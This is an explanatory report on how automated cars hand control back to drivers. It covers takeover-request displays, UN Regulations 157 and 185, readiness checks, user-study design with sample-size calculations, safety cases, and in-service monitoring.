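Few experiments have changed how the controls themselves appear during a handback. The closest is a 2022 simulator study by Muthumani and Wang, which Van Grondelle and colleagues summarise. Twenty-four people played a game on a touchscreen until the car asked them to take a more active role. Each person tried three interfaces, all of which had icons, sounds, spoken messages and a vibrating seat belt. One also had 33 small lights on the steering wheel, and another had 20 lights on the windscreen. For a planned change, the lights went out one by one to the sound of a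 ticking clock, and for an unplanned change they pulsed red.

Two-thirds of participants liked the steering wheel lights best. That version also scored highest for usability and desirability, but the differences were not statistically significant. The summary gives participants' opinions but no takeover times, so it cannot show whether a lit wheel makes people faster or better at taking over.

Later MEDIATOR trials also had mixed results. Participants liked being able to see the steering wheel lights without looking away from the road, but some found the colours too abstract and had to learn what they meant. In an Italian road study, people preferred an urgent warning that combined sound with a tug or vibration of the seat belt, and wanted it to escalate faster. Designers can't tell from either finding how many seconds the light itself saves.

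There is stronger evidence for naming the action the driver needs to take. In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues (2017) had 17 people read a magazine while a simulated car drove. One drive used only a tone to tell them to take over, and the other added a spoken message. With speech, people put the magazine away and placed their hands on the wheel sooner. They did not look at the road any sooner, since the tone alone was enough to make them look up.

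This experiment was small, had only one takeover per drive, and did not compare different wordings. It still supports telling the BMW driver to hold the wheel, because spoken messages shortened the step at which his takeover failed. A spoken message that only repeated "take over now" might not have helped him, because he already believed he was taking over.

Other cues help drivers choose a manoeuvre. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (2019), Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues projected graphics onto the simulated road for 25 people. One version highlighted the slow vehicle ahead, another coloured the neighbouring lane red or green to show whether it was free, and a third used an arrow to recommend a manoeuvre. No version significantly changed how soon drivers first reacted, but with the coloured lane or the arrow, they more often chose correctly between braking and changing lanes.

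Borojeni, Chuang and colleagues (2016) did find faster responses in *Assisting Drivers with Ambient Take-Over Requests in Highly Automated Driving* when lights in the driver's peripheral vision also conveyed information about the situation. Drivers kept a larger margin before a collision too, without a higher workload. The two experiments used different displays and situations, so their results don't prove that peripheral lights are better than graphics on the road. Both cues depended on the car detecting which way was safe, which it may be unable to do if it is handing back control because its sensors have failed.

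A staged request gives people a reason to stop what they are doing before the final alarm. *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars* (Van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen, 2017) tested sounds that came well before the handover. Participants who heard them looked at the road more before the handover and stopped using their phones earlier than those who got no early alert. MEDIATOR used a similar pattern for every change of mode, with two signals to prepare the driver and a third at the moment of the change. Its designers varied the intervals according to the situation, but some participants found the sequence too slow and wanted to adjust it.

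None of these experiments tested a cue for the brake pedal or the demister. The steering wheel is the easiest control to find, so an experiment with a lit wheel may understate the benefit of lighting a control that the commuter has to search for. On this evidence, sound and vibration are good for getting attention, and speech can help bring the driver's hands back to the wheel. The specific benefit of lighting a control is still unknown.

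### Ten seconds at motorway speed

Under Regulation No. 157, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the takeover request starts before beginning its automatic stop, but it may begin at once if the vehicle or the system has a severe failure. The car keeps driving during the request and may slow down. Within four seconds, it must escalate the request and, unless it is standing still, add a warning the driver can feel.

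At a constant 95 km/h, or 26.4 metres per second, a car travels about 264 metres in ten seconds. The table adds the distance needed to stop at 4 m/s², the deceleration that the system must normally aim not to exceed.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum forward sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 83 m |
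| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

(The totals are rounded separately. The sensor range at 95 km/h lies between the regulation's values for 90 and 100 km/h.)

When the car knows about an event in advance, such as the exit where the feature must end, it has to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point if nobody responds. If the car holds 130 km/h for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the request must come at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the exit. A gentler stop would need an earlier request.

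When something unexpected happens, the car issues the takeover request as soon as it detects the problem. A sensor with the minimum range for 130 km/h would detect an obstacle 150 metres ahead, which the car would reach in about four seconds. Some of the heavily distracted drivers in the German insurers' study would not have been ready at the controls by then, since it took six to seven seconds for 90 per cent of them to be ready. The system therefore has to brake or steer around the obstacle itself rather than rely on the takeover request to avoid a collision.

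In the experiments, ten seconds was enough for most people to reach the controls but too short for many of them to regain a full picture of the traffic. Taking hold of the wheel attentively can also end automated driving at once, so a driver who grabs it after two seconds can lose the other eight seconds to look around while the system drives. A display that hurries drivers towards the wheel can therefore reduce the help they get. Where the situation allows, "Look ahead, then take the wheel" may be a better instruction than a flashing picture of hands, though the regulation still requires a picture of hands and the steering control.

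If the commuter has not responded when the stop begins, the signal has to change to show greater urgency. The regulation suggests a flashing red steering control with moving hands. At 130 km/h, before braking has reduced the speed, the car travels about 36 metres each second. That is a good reason to test whether the moving hands make drivers respond sooner, since the distance alone doesn't show that they do.

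### How the car decides that the user is ready

Regulation No. 157 requires the car to check the driver's availability long before a handback. The car must have detected at least two different signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a driving control. Otherwise, it gives a distinctive warning, followed within 15 seconds by a takeover request. It also issues a takeover request if the driver has been out of the seat for more than a second.

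Under these limits, up to 45 seconds could pass between the last valid signs and the request, and another ten before the car begins to stop. The system keeps driving throughout those 55 seconds, but someone who dozes off just after blinking may be deeply asleep by the time the alarm sounds. A display that occasionally asks for a small response could reveal this sooner, but it would annoy drivers who are awake.

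UN Regulation No. 185 requires the fallback user to be touching the steering control and looking at "the driving task relevant area" before the system finishes handing over. UNECE's April 2026 proposal for the accompanying guidance lists seven zones in this area, counting each window and mirror separately. The user may need to have looked at only one zone or at several, depending on the feature and the driving situation. The guidance is due to be adopted in March 2027, according to the working party's timetable.

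The number of zones a driver needs to check before taking over depends on the situation. If the commuter's car has stopped in a queue and the lane ahead is clear, a look through the windscreen may tell them most of what they need. Before merging at 100 km/h, they also need to check a mirror and a side window. A system that accepts one zone in every situation would be simpler, but it could return control to someone who has not seen the car beside them.

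The newer guidance counts looks at the instrument display towards its gaze test, whereas Regulation No. 157 does not list the instruments in its test of attention. Under the newer guidance, a bright message on the display could therefore help the commuter pass the test without looking outside, and the better the message attracts attention, the more often this could happen. The car should also require at least one look at the road, and the message should be short enough not to delay that look.

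Even a look through the windscreen shows only where the driver's eyes are pointing. A driver can stare at brake lights while still thinking about an email, so Canada, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and their co-sponsors want to require an appropriate response as well. The system could test for one by reducing its steering slightly and waiting for the driver to correct it, but this takes time and some spare road, so it suits a planned exit better than a sudden failure.

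The same group proposed that an ADSF-1 feature should go straight to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a safe transfer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid relying on an unprepared fallback user. Another proposal would ease the warnings once the user is re-engaging and enough time remains. Easing them could be as useful as the initial alarm, since a user who is already looking at the road and holding the wheel has to think, and a loud alarm makes that harder.

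These proposals refer to the "time available for transition", but GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of them give no figure in seconds. A manufacturer could allow longer for a handback at high speed or in dense traffic than for one in a slow queue. It would then have to show that the allowance suits its slower users, and could not rely on the meta-analysis's 2.72-second average to do so.

### When the car keeps steering

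The commuter may prefer to switch from automated driving straight to driver assistance, in which the car keeps steering but they must supervise it. Regulation No. 157 forbids the car from making that switch automatically.

Germany and the United Kingdom proposed a different approach for the new framework. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025) lists their paper of 3 December 2025 as a "Proposal to permit ADS fallback to ADAS assisted driving". (ADAS, or advanced driver assistance systems, means driver assistance.) The catalogue records no decision on the paper. In May 2026 the expert group listed transitions from automated to assisted driving among existing items that needed amendment or improvement, and it has since postponed the question to its second phase of work.

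There is a reasonable case for allowing the change. Drivers in Merat's simulator needed more than half a minute to steady their position in the lane, and steering assistance could help during that time. The change would also spare the commuter from searching for the assistance button just after taking over. Two of the drivers in Gothenburg expected the car to return to the assistance they had been using before, so an automatic change would have done what they expected.

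But the help with steering also removes the clearest sign that the commuter's role has changed, because the car may stay in its lane until it meets something it can't handle. The reminder to hold the wheel may come late. One Volvo in the 2018 comparison waited 12 seconds before its first hands-off warning, and a car travelling at 95 km/h covers about 317 metres in that time. A commuter who is holding the wheel but not supervising might get no warning at all.

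Assistance systems are also becoming more capable. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January a UN working party endorsed standards that permit previously restricted features, and calls the resulting technology risky. As assistance systems do more, they will feel more like the automated driving that has just ended.

Whether the car hands back to assisted driving should depend on the reason for the handback. If traffic has simply become too fast for the traffic-jam feature, assistance designed for motorway speeds may work well. If heavy rain has obscured the view of a camera that both systems use, or roadworks have covered the lane markings, assistance could fail for the same reason as the automated system. In those cases, the car should hand back to manual driving or stop.

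The display also has to show a more complicated division of work. A picture of hands on a wheel is clear when the person must steer, but it could suggest manual driving when the car is still steering. MEDIATOR used an icon of one hand on a steering wheel to mean that the driver only had to monitor, and Van Grondelle and colleagues report that it confused some participants. In another MEDIATOR experiment, 16 people understood displays of the automation's status better than displays of their own task. An icon of the task is evidently not enough, although a short sentence such as "The car is steering. You must watch the road" might be clearer than either kind of display.

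Muthumani and Wang's experiment with the lit steering wheel was close to this situation because it involved changes between automated and assisted driving. Participants rated the lights favourably, but a safety case would need evidence of whether they then supervised the car. A suitable test would compare a handback to manual driving with a handback to assistance, then have the assistance make a mistake 20 or 30 seconds later. If drivers touched the wheel promptly but failed to correct the mistake, the car would have recorded a handback that they had not completed.

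Until such results exist, it is safer to hand back to manual driving and let the user switch on assistance with a separate action. If regulators allow a direct change from automated to assisted driving, the automated system should keep full responsibility until the user has looked at the road and responded to it. The car should then announce the user's new role with a sound and a message that stays on the display.

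## How can a manufacturer show that users will find and use the right controls?

A manufacturer can have experts inspect the controls, watch ordinary people use them in a simulator or on a test track, and monitor the cars after sale. Each method misses something. An expert can quickly spot an unlabelled button but already knows what it does. A sold car can record every press of the button, but not the times when someone needed it and could not find it.

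### What experts can find with a checklist

In 2019 human factors researchers published a protocol for testing the displays of automated cars. It starts with a list of the car's modes and the changes between them. The commuter's car has three modes (manual, assisted and automated driving) and six possible changes between them. A car with eight modes, like the BMW that TNO tested, could have up to 56 changes. Some changes need more than one test, because a takeover request before a motorway exit may look different from one after a sensor failure.

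At least two experts then work through every case with a checklist. One item is that the car should display its mode continuously. The car fails if an indicator is missing, appears too briefly or looks the same as another. The experts aim to confirm that the car gives the minimum information in US guidance from 2017: whether the ADS is working properly, driving, unavailable, faulty or asking the person to take over.

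An inspection like this is cheap enough to repeat with every prototype. If it also covered whether users can reach the controls, it would have caught the problem with the horn button in the closed compartment in Las Vegas. But the protocol concentrates on mode indicators, and the researchers accept that a full evaluation should also test whether people understand how to switch modes. They leave out controllability and misuse. A car with a clear symbol for automated driving could therefore pass even if its accelerator worked only when the driver gripped the wheel.

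Developers can ask broader questions with a checklist from L3Pilot, an EU-funded project that tested automated cars. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) contains 155 main questions on topics including misuse, controllability, driver training and software updates. Developers may answer "no" to a question, and if they skip one, they should record why. A completed checklist shows that somebody thought about a problem, but the solution may still be poor.

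Approval authorities could check the design process instead. In *User-centred design for type approval of AD(A)S*, De Goede, Jansen and van Grondelle (2022) note a lack of specifications for safe interaction between users and these systems, and propose auditing the user-centred design process. An auditor might ask which prototypes users tried and what the manufacturer changed when they struggled. This would work even for controls that no rule mentions yet. But a careful process can still produce a confusing button, so the auditor would also need to see how users did with the finished car.

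### What tests with ordinary users can find

The 2019 protocol calls for user tests with at least 20 people, with five in each of four age groups from 18–24 to over 54. None should work for the manufacturer. The researchers tell them only that they will use automated driving and driver assistance, and do not explain the symbols or the driver's duties, since many owners will never receive an explanation either. In about an hour, each person can go through every change of mode at least twice, so the researchers see both the first attempt and some of the learning, which levels off after 30 to 40 minutes.

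Researchers can stage a dangerous situation safely in a simulator and repeat it exactly, but participants know they can't be hurt. A car on a test track has real pedals and glass, but staging a convincing traffic jam there takes many cars and drivers. In both places, participants know somebody is watching and probably expect something to happen.

The protocol keeps the traffic simple and triggers takeover requests for no visible reason. If it began to rain during a request, a participant might take over because of the rain without having understood the display. This is a fair way to test a display, but it can't show whether people find a control when road conditions require it, such as the wiper control in rain. A study of controls therefore needs some events without a visible cause and at least one with an obvious cause.

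The researchers also recommend combining observation with interviews. People forget what they saw, and a hand on the wheel can mean several things.

### A study for the commuter's car

Suppose the manufacturer of the commuter's car runs a study to find out whether a first-time user can take over from the traffic-jam feature and clear the windscreen if the automatic wipers do not come on. The study uses a simulator with the car's real cabin.

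Fifty-nine licensed drivers participate, a number calculated in the next part. They range from new drivers to people over 75, and some have never used driver assistance. The researchers tell each driver: "This car has driver assistance and can drive itself in some traffic. Use your phone whenever you think the car allows it." Participants get no manual and no warning that anything unusual will happen.

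| Minutes | What happens | What the researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The participant drives up to a queue, and the automated feature becomes available | Presses the right button and keeps driving until the car confirms |
| 5–15 | The car drives while the participant reads or types | Does not disturb the driving controls |
| 15–20 | The car issues a takeover request for no visible reason | Looks ahead, takes the wheel and drives |
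| 20–28 | The participant switches on driver assistance when asked | Keeps watching the road |
| 28–38 | In a second queue, a text message asks the participant to leave at the next exit | Ends automated driving without a takeover request |
| 38–50 | After a third queue and takeover request, a lorry throws dirty water over the windscreen | Uses the wipers |

Two seconds after the participant takes over, at 50 km/h, a lorry splashes dirty water across the projected view. The researchers have disabled the automatic wipers, but the wiper control lights up as it would in the finished car. The dirt clears only when the participant uses the wipers or washer. The splash happens once, at the end of the test, because participants would then be watching for another lorry.

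The researchers fix the pass criteria before the first session. To pass, a participant must:

- operate the wipers or washer without help
- do so within five seconds of the water hitting the windscreen
- make no mistaken input that changes the car's speed, direction or mode
- say correctly in an interview afterwards who was driving when the water hit

Slowing down on purpose is sensible, so it doesn't count as a mistake. The five-second limit is only an example, and a manufacturer would have to justify its limit from the car's speed and the likely distance to the car ahead. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 69 metres in five seconds.

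The study would not show whether lighting the wiper control helped, because every participant saw it lit. To test that, the researchers would need a second group that saw it unlit. If the light raised the success rate from 80 to 95 per cent, they would need about 76 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

### How much do 20 successes prove?

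If a proportion *p* of all users would pass, the chance that *n* independent participants all pass is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. The 95 per cent lower bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 participants, the result is 0.861. If fewer than 86 per cent of users could do the task, all 20 participants would succeed in fewer than one in 20 such studies. The 2019 protocol uses almost the same rule, treating 20 passes out of 20 as support for a success rate of 85 per cent.

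A target rate of *p* requires *n* = ln 0.05 / ln *p* participants, rounded up. The last column of the table below gives the number required if the manufacturer decides beforehand to allow one failure.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Participants if nobody fails | Participants if one person fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A test with 20 or even 59 successes cannot demonstrate the 99 per cent success rate required for ISO 26262's "simple to control" rating. Demonstrating 99.9 per cent would take 2,995 successes without a failure.

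Small studies are therefore bad at finding rare errors. If one user in 100 makes a dangerous mistake, a study of 20 people has an 82 per cent chance of including no one who makes it. On the road, the same mistake could happen often. If 100,000 cars each hand back control 400 times a year, and the driver has to work the wipers by hand at once in one handback out of 1,000, drivers will need to do this 40,000 times a year. They would fail 400 times if 99 per cent of attempts succeeded, and about 5,600 times if 86 per cent did.

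Large studies, on the other hand, reject good designs. If exactly 99 per cent of users succeed with a design, it has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 participants without a failure. A design needs a true success rate of more than 99.9 per cent to have an 80 per cent chance.

The formula also assumes that the participants are a random sample of users and that one person's result doesn't affect another's. Twenty people who each use the wipers 15 times do not count as 300 participants, because a person who knows where the lever is will find it every time. The manufacturer must report every test it runs. A design that works for 90 per cent of users has a 12 per cent chance of passing a 20-person test, but if the manufacturer runs the test five times, the chance of passing at least once is almost half.

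### Who should take part?

On 30 April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on two paragraphs of UN Regulation No. 185 that affect these choices. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance on paragraph 8.3.2.4.1.4 says that test users should have the behaviour, skills and characteristics of the people who can reasonably be expected to use the system, and should not all be engineers. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to provide calculations explaining the number of participants and the assumptions behind it. A manufacturer could use the formula above for these calculations.

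In its proposal for paragraph 7.3.2.14, the Commission deleted the references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs. "Sufficient" testing now refers to the scope of the tests on the fallback response, and the manufacturer is encouraged to justify the number and choice of scenarios.

This is somewhat reasonable, since testing 50 traffic scenarios needs a different justification from testing 50 people. But a manufacturer who read only the second paragraph could test many kinds of handback on very few people. It would be safer to apply the advice on participant numbers wherever the result depends on what a user does.

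Even a representative sample provides little evidence about small groups within it. If three of the 59 participants are colour-blind and all three pass, the lower bound on the success rate for colour-blind users is only 37 per cent. The manufacturer would need a separate study of the parts of the interface that rely on colour. Drivers with hearing loss may miss a spoken instruction, and someone with a weak grip may be unable to trigger a sensor in the steering wheel. Because these groups are small, the average success rate can be high even if none of their members can use a particular control.

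Robotaxi tests need an even wider range of participants, because passengers do not need a driving licence. A test of the stop request should include blind passengers, wheelchair users, people who cannot read the language on the screen, and, if the operator lets children ride alone, children.

If every test participant first watches a five-minute training video, the result applies only to people who have watched it. The manufacturer could make the video a condition of switching on the feature, but the car would have to detect when the owner lends it to somebody else. Testing untrained people is simpler, and the result also applies to people using hired or borrowed cars.

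### The safety case

Regulation No. 185 requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the new rules also require audited safety processes and credible testing. According to UNECE, the safety case in the matching global regulation demonstrates that the system can safely perform the whole dynamic driving task, with evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests. A notice in the US Federal Register lists the safety of interactions between the user and the system among the draft's other provisions. A manufacturer therefore needs evidence about the user as well as the car's driving.

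The argument usually consists of claims, each with its own evidence. For the wipers in the commuter's car, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The driver can reach the wiper lever, and it works throughout the handback | Measurements and expert inspection | A seat position that nobody measured |
| The driver rarely needs the lever, because the automatic wipers start in time | Sensor tests in rain and spray | Dirt that the sensor cannot detect |
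| When drivers need the lever, at least 95 per cent use it within five seconds | The study with 59 successes | Real drivers who are sleepier than the participants |

A small study is more useful when the manufacturer combines the claims. If drivers need the lever in one handback out of 1,000 and no more than 5 per cent of them fail, at most one handback in 20,000 goes wrong in this way. That would still be up to 2,000 failures a year for the 100,000 cars in the earlier example. The manufacturer would have to show that few of these failures could cause a crash, improve the automatic wipers, or test more people.

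The assessor can check the claims with confirmatory tests. Another Commission proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor choose test scenarios based on the safety claims, including some outside the operational design domain. An assessor who doubted the last claim could repeat the dirty-water event with new participants. The proposal also allows virtual tests, but these are better for checking how the car drives than for finding out what confuses people, because a simulated driver misreads a symbol only in ways that somebody has programmed.

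The regulation may not always make clear what the assessor has to check. In September 2026 the United Kingdom reported mismatches between the requirements in sections 6 and 7 and the assessment provisions in section 8. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements have no specific assessment provision. Section 6 contains the rules on deactivation and on what the system must show its user. If any of these rules lack an assessment provision, manufacturers and assessors could be left to decide for themselves what counts as proof.

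### Habits, misuse and software updates

A commuter who uses the feature twice a day will have about 400 handbacks a year, almost all of them uneventful. Practice makes the wheel and the off switch easier to find, but it can also teach the commuter to grab the wheel at the first chime without looking up, or to dismiss messages unread. A one-hour study can't detect these habits. The manufacturer could lend cars to participants for three months and then bring the participants to a test track for the dirty-water event. It should also ask them to request a safe stop, since they will probably never have done so.

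Misuse needs a different kind of test because people rarely break rules in front of a researcher. An owner might hang a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers a grip, or recline the seat and go to sleep. A manufacturer can pay people to try to defeat the safeguards and read owners' forums for tricks. The car passes these tests if it detects the misuse and responds safely.

A software update can undo what users have learned. If an update moves the stop request from the left of the screen to the right, an experienced owner may do worse than a beginner, because the owner reaches for the old place. The manufacturer should test the new version on people who have used the old one for months, as well as on newcomers. The 59 successes apply to the version tested, and the manufacturer needs a good reason to rely on them after changing anything that affects the task.

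Some updates change how a control responds without changing how it looks. For example, new software for the camera that watches the driver might alter which glances count as attention, so that a light grip on the wheel no longer ends automated driving. An October 2026 Dutch presentation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs proposes managing AI in vehicles through audited company processes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. That could speed up useful corrections, but the process would have to identify updates that change how a control responds and require new user tests for them.

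The UN expert group's list for its next phase of work includes system updates, the thresholds that apply to them, and "HMI commonality", or how far interfaces should be alike. More similar interfaces would help people who change cars and would limit how much an update could rearrange an interface.

### What cars on the road can record

Monitoring cars after sale can cover far more handovers than user studies can. The 100,000 cars in the example would hand back control 40 million times a year, enough to reveal errors far rarer than one in 1,000. Xinhua reports that the new rules require manufacturers to monitor and report on performance in service and to fit a data storage system. The table shows what a manufacturer could learn if the car logged the mode and every input.

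| Situation | What the data could show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| A driver presses the accelerator without gripping the wheel | The press, the missing grip and the delay before the driver took over | What the driver expected the pedal to do |
| Nobody answers a takeover request | How long the request lasted and where the car stopped | Whether the user was asleep, ill or confused |
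| A driver switches on the wipers 12 seconds after a handback | The delay | Whether the driver was searching for the lever or saw no need for it |
| No passenger uses the stop request for a month | The absence of requests | Whether anyone wanted to stop and could not find the button |
| A driver wrongly believes that assistance is on | Perhaps nothing, if the road is straight | The mistake itself |

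To calculate an error rate, the manufacturer also has to know how often people needed the control. For the wipers, it can estimate this by counting handbacks during which the rain sensor detected water, although this would miss cases in which the sensor failed. No such sensor detects when a passenger wants to get out of a robotaxi, but short questions to a sample of users after a trip, complaints, and calls to the operator would help.

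The records that the rules require may also cover too short a time. An amendment to the global regulation, listed by UNECE, sets the recording interval for images at seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If a driver crashes 12 seconds after a takeover request begins, the images start five seconds into the request. They would not show the driver's first response or the quarter of an hour in which the windscreen slowly misted over.

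Many mistakes with controls will never be reported to the authorities because they do not lead to a crash or near-crash. The draft guidance that UNECE describes includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. A driver who spends eight seconds looking for the demister on an empty road would probably fall below these thresholds, so the manufacturer would have to look for such cases in its own data.

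Regulators are also considering indicators that give earlier warning. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research that used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test measures such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this distance scored 0.883 for separating crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These measures could show that cars get too close to others after handbacks, but not which control caused the problem.

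A manufacturer could add indicators of its own, such as how often users press the accelerator without gripping the steering wheel, or cancel automated driving within five seconds of starting it. If one of these rose after an update, the manufacturer could invite some of the affected drivers to a simulator and watch what they do. It would need their consent, and images from inside the cabin raise privacy concerns.
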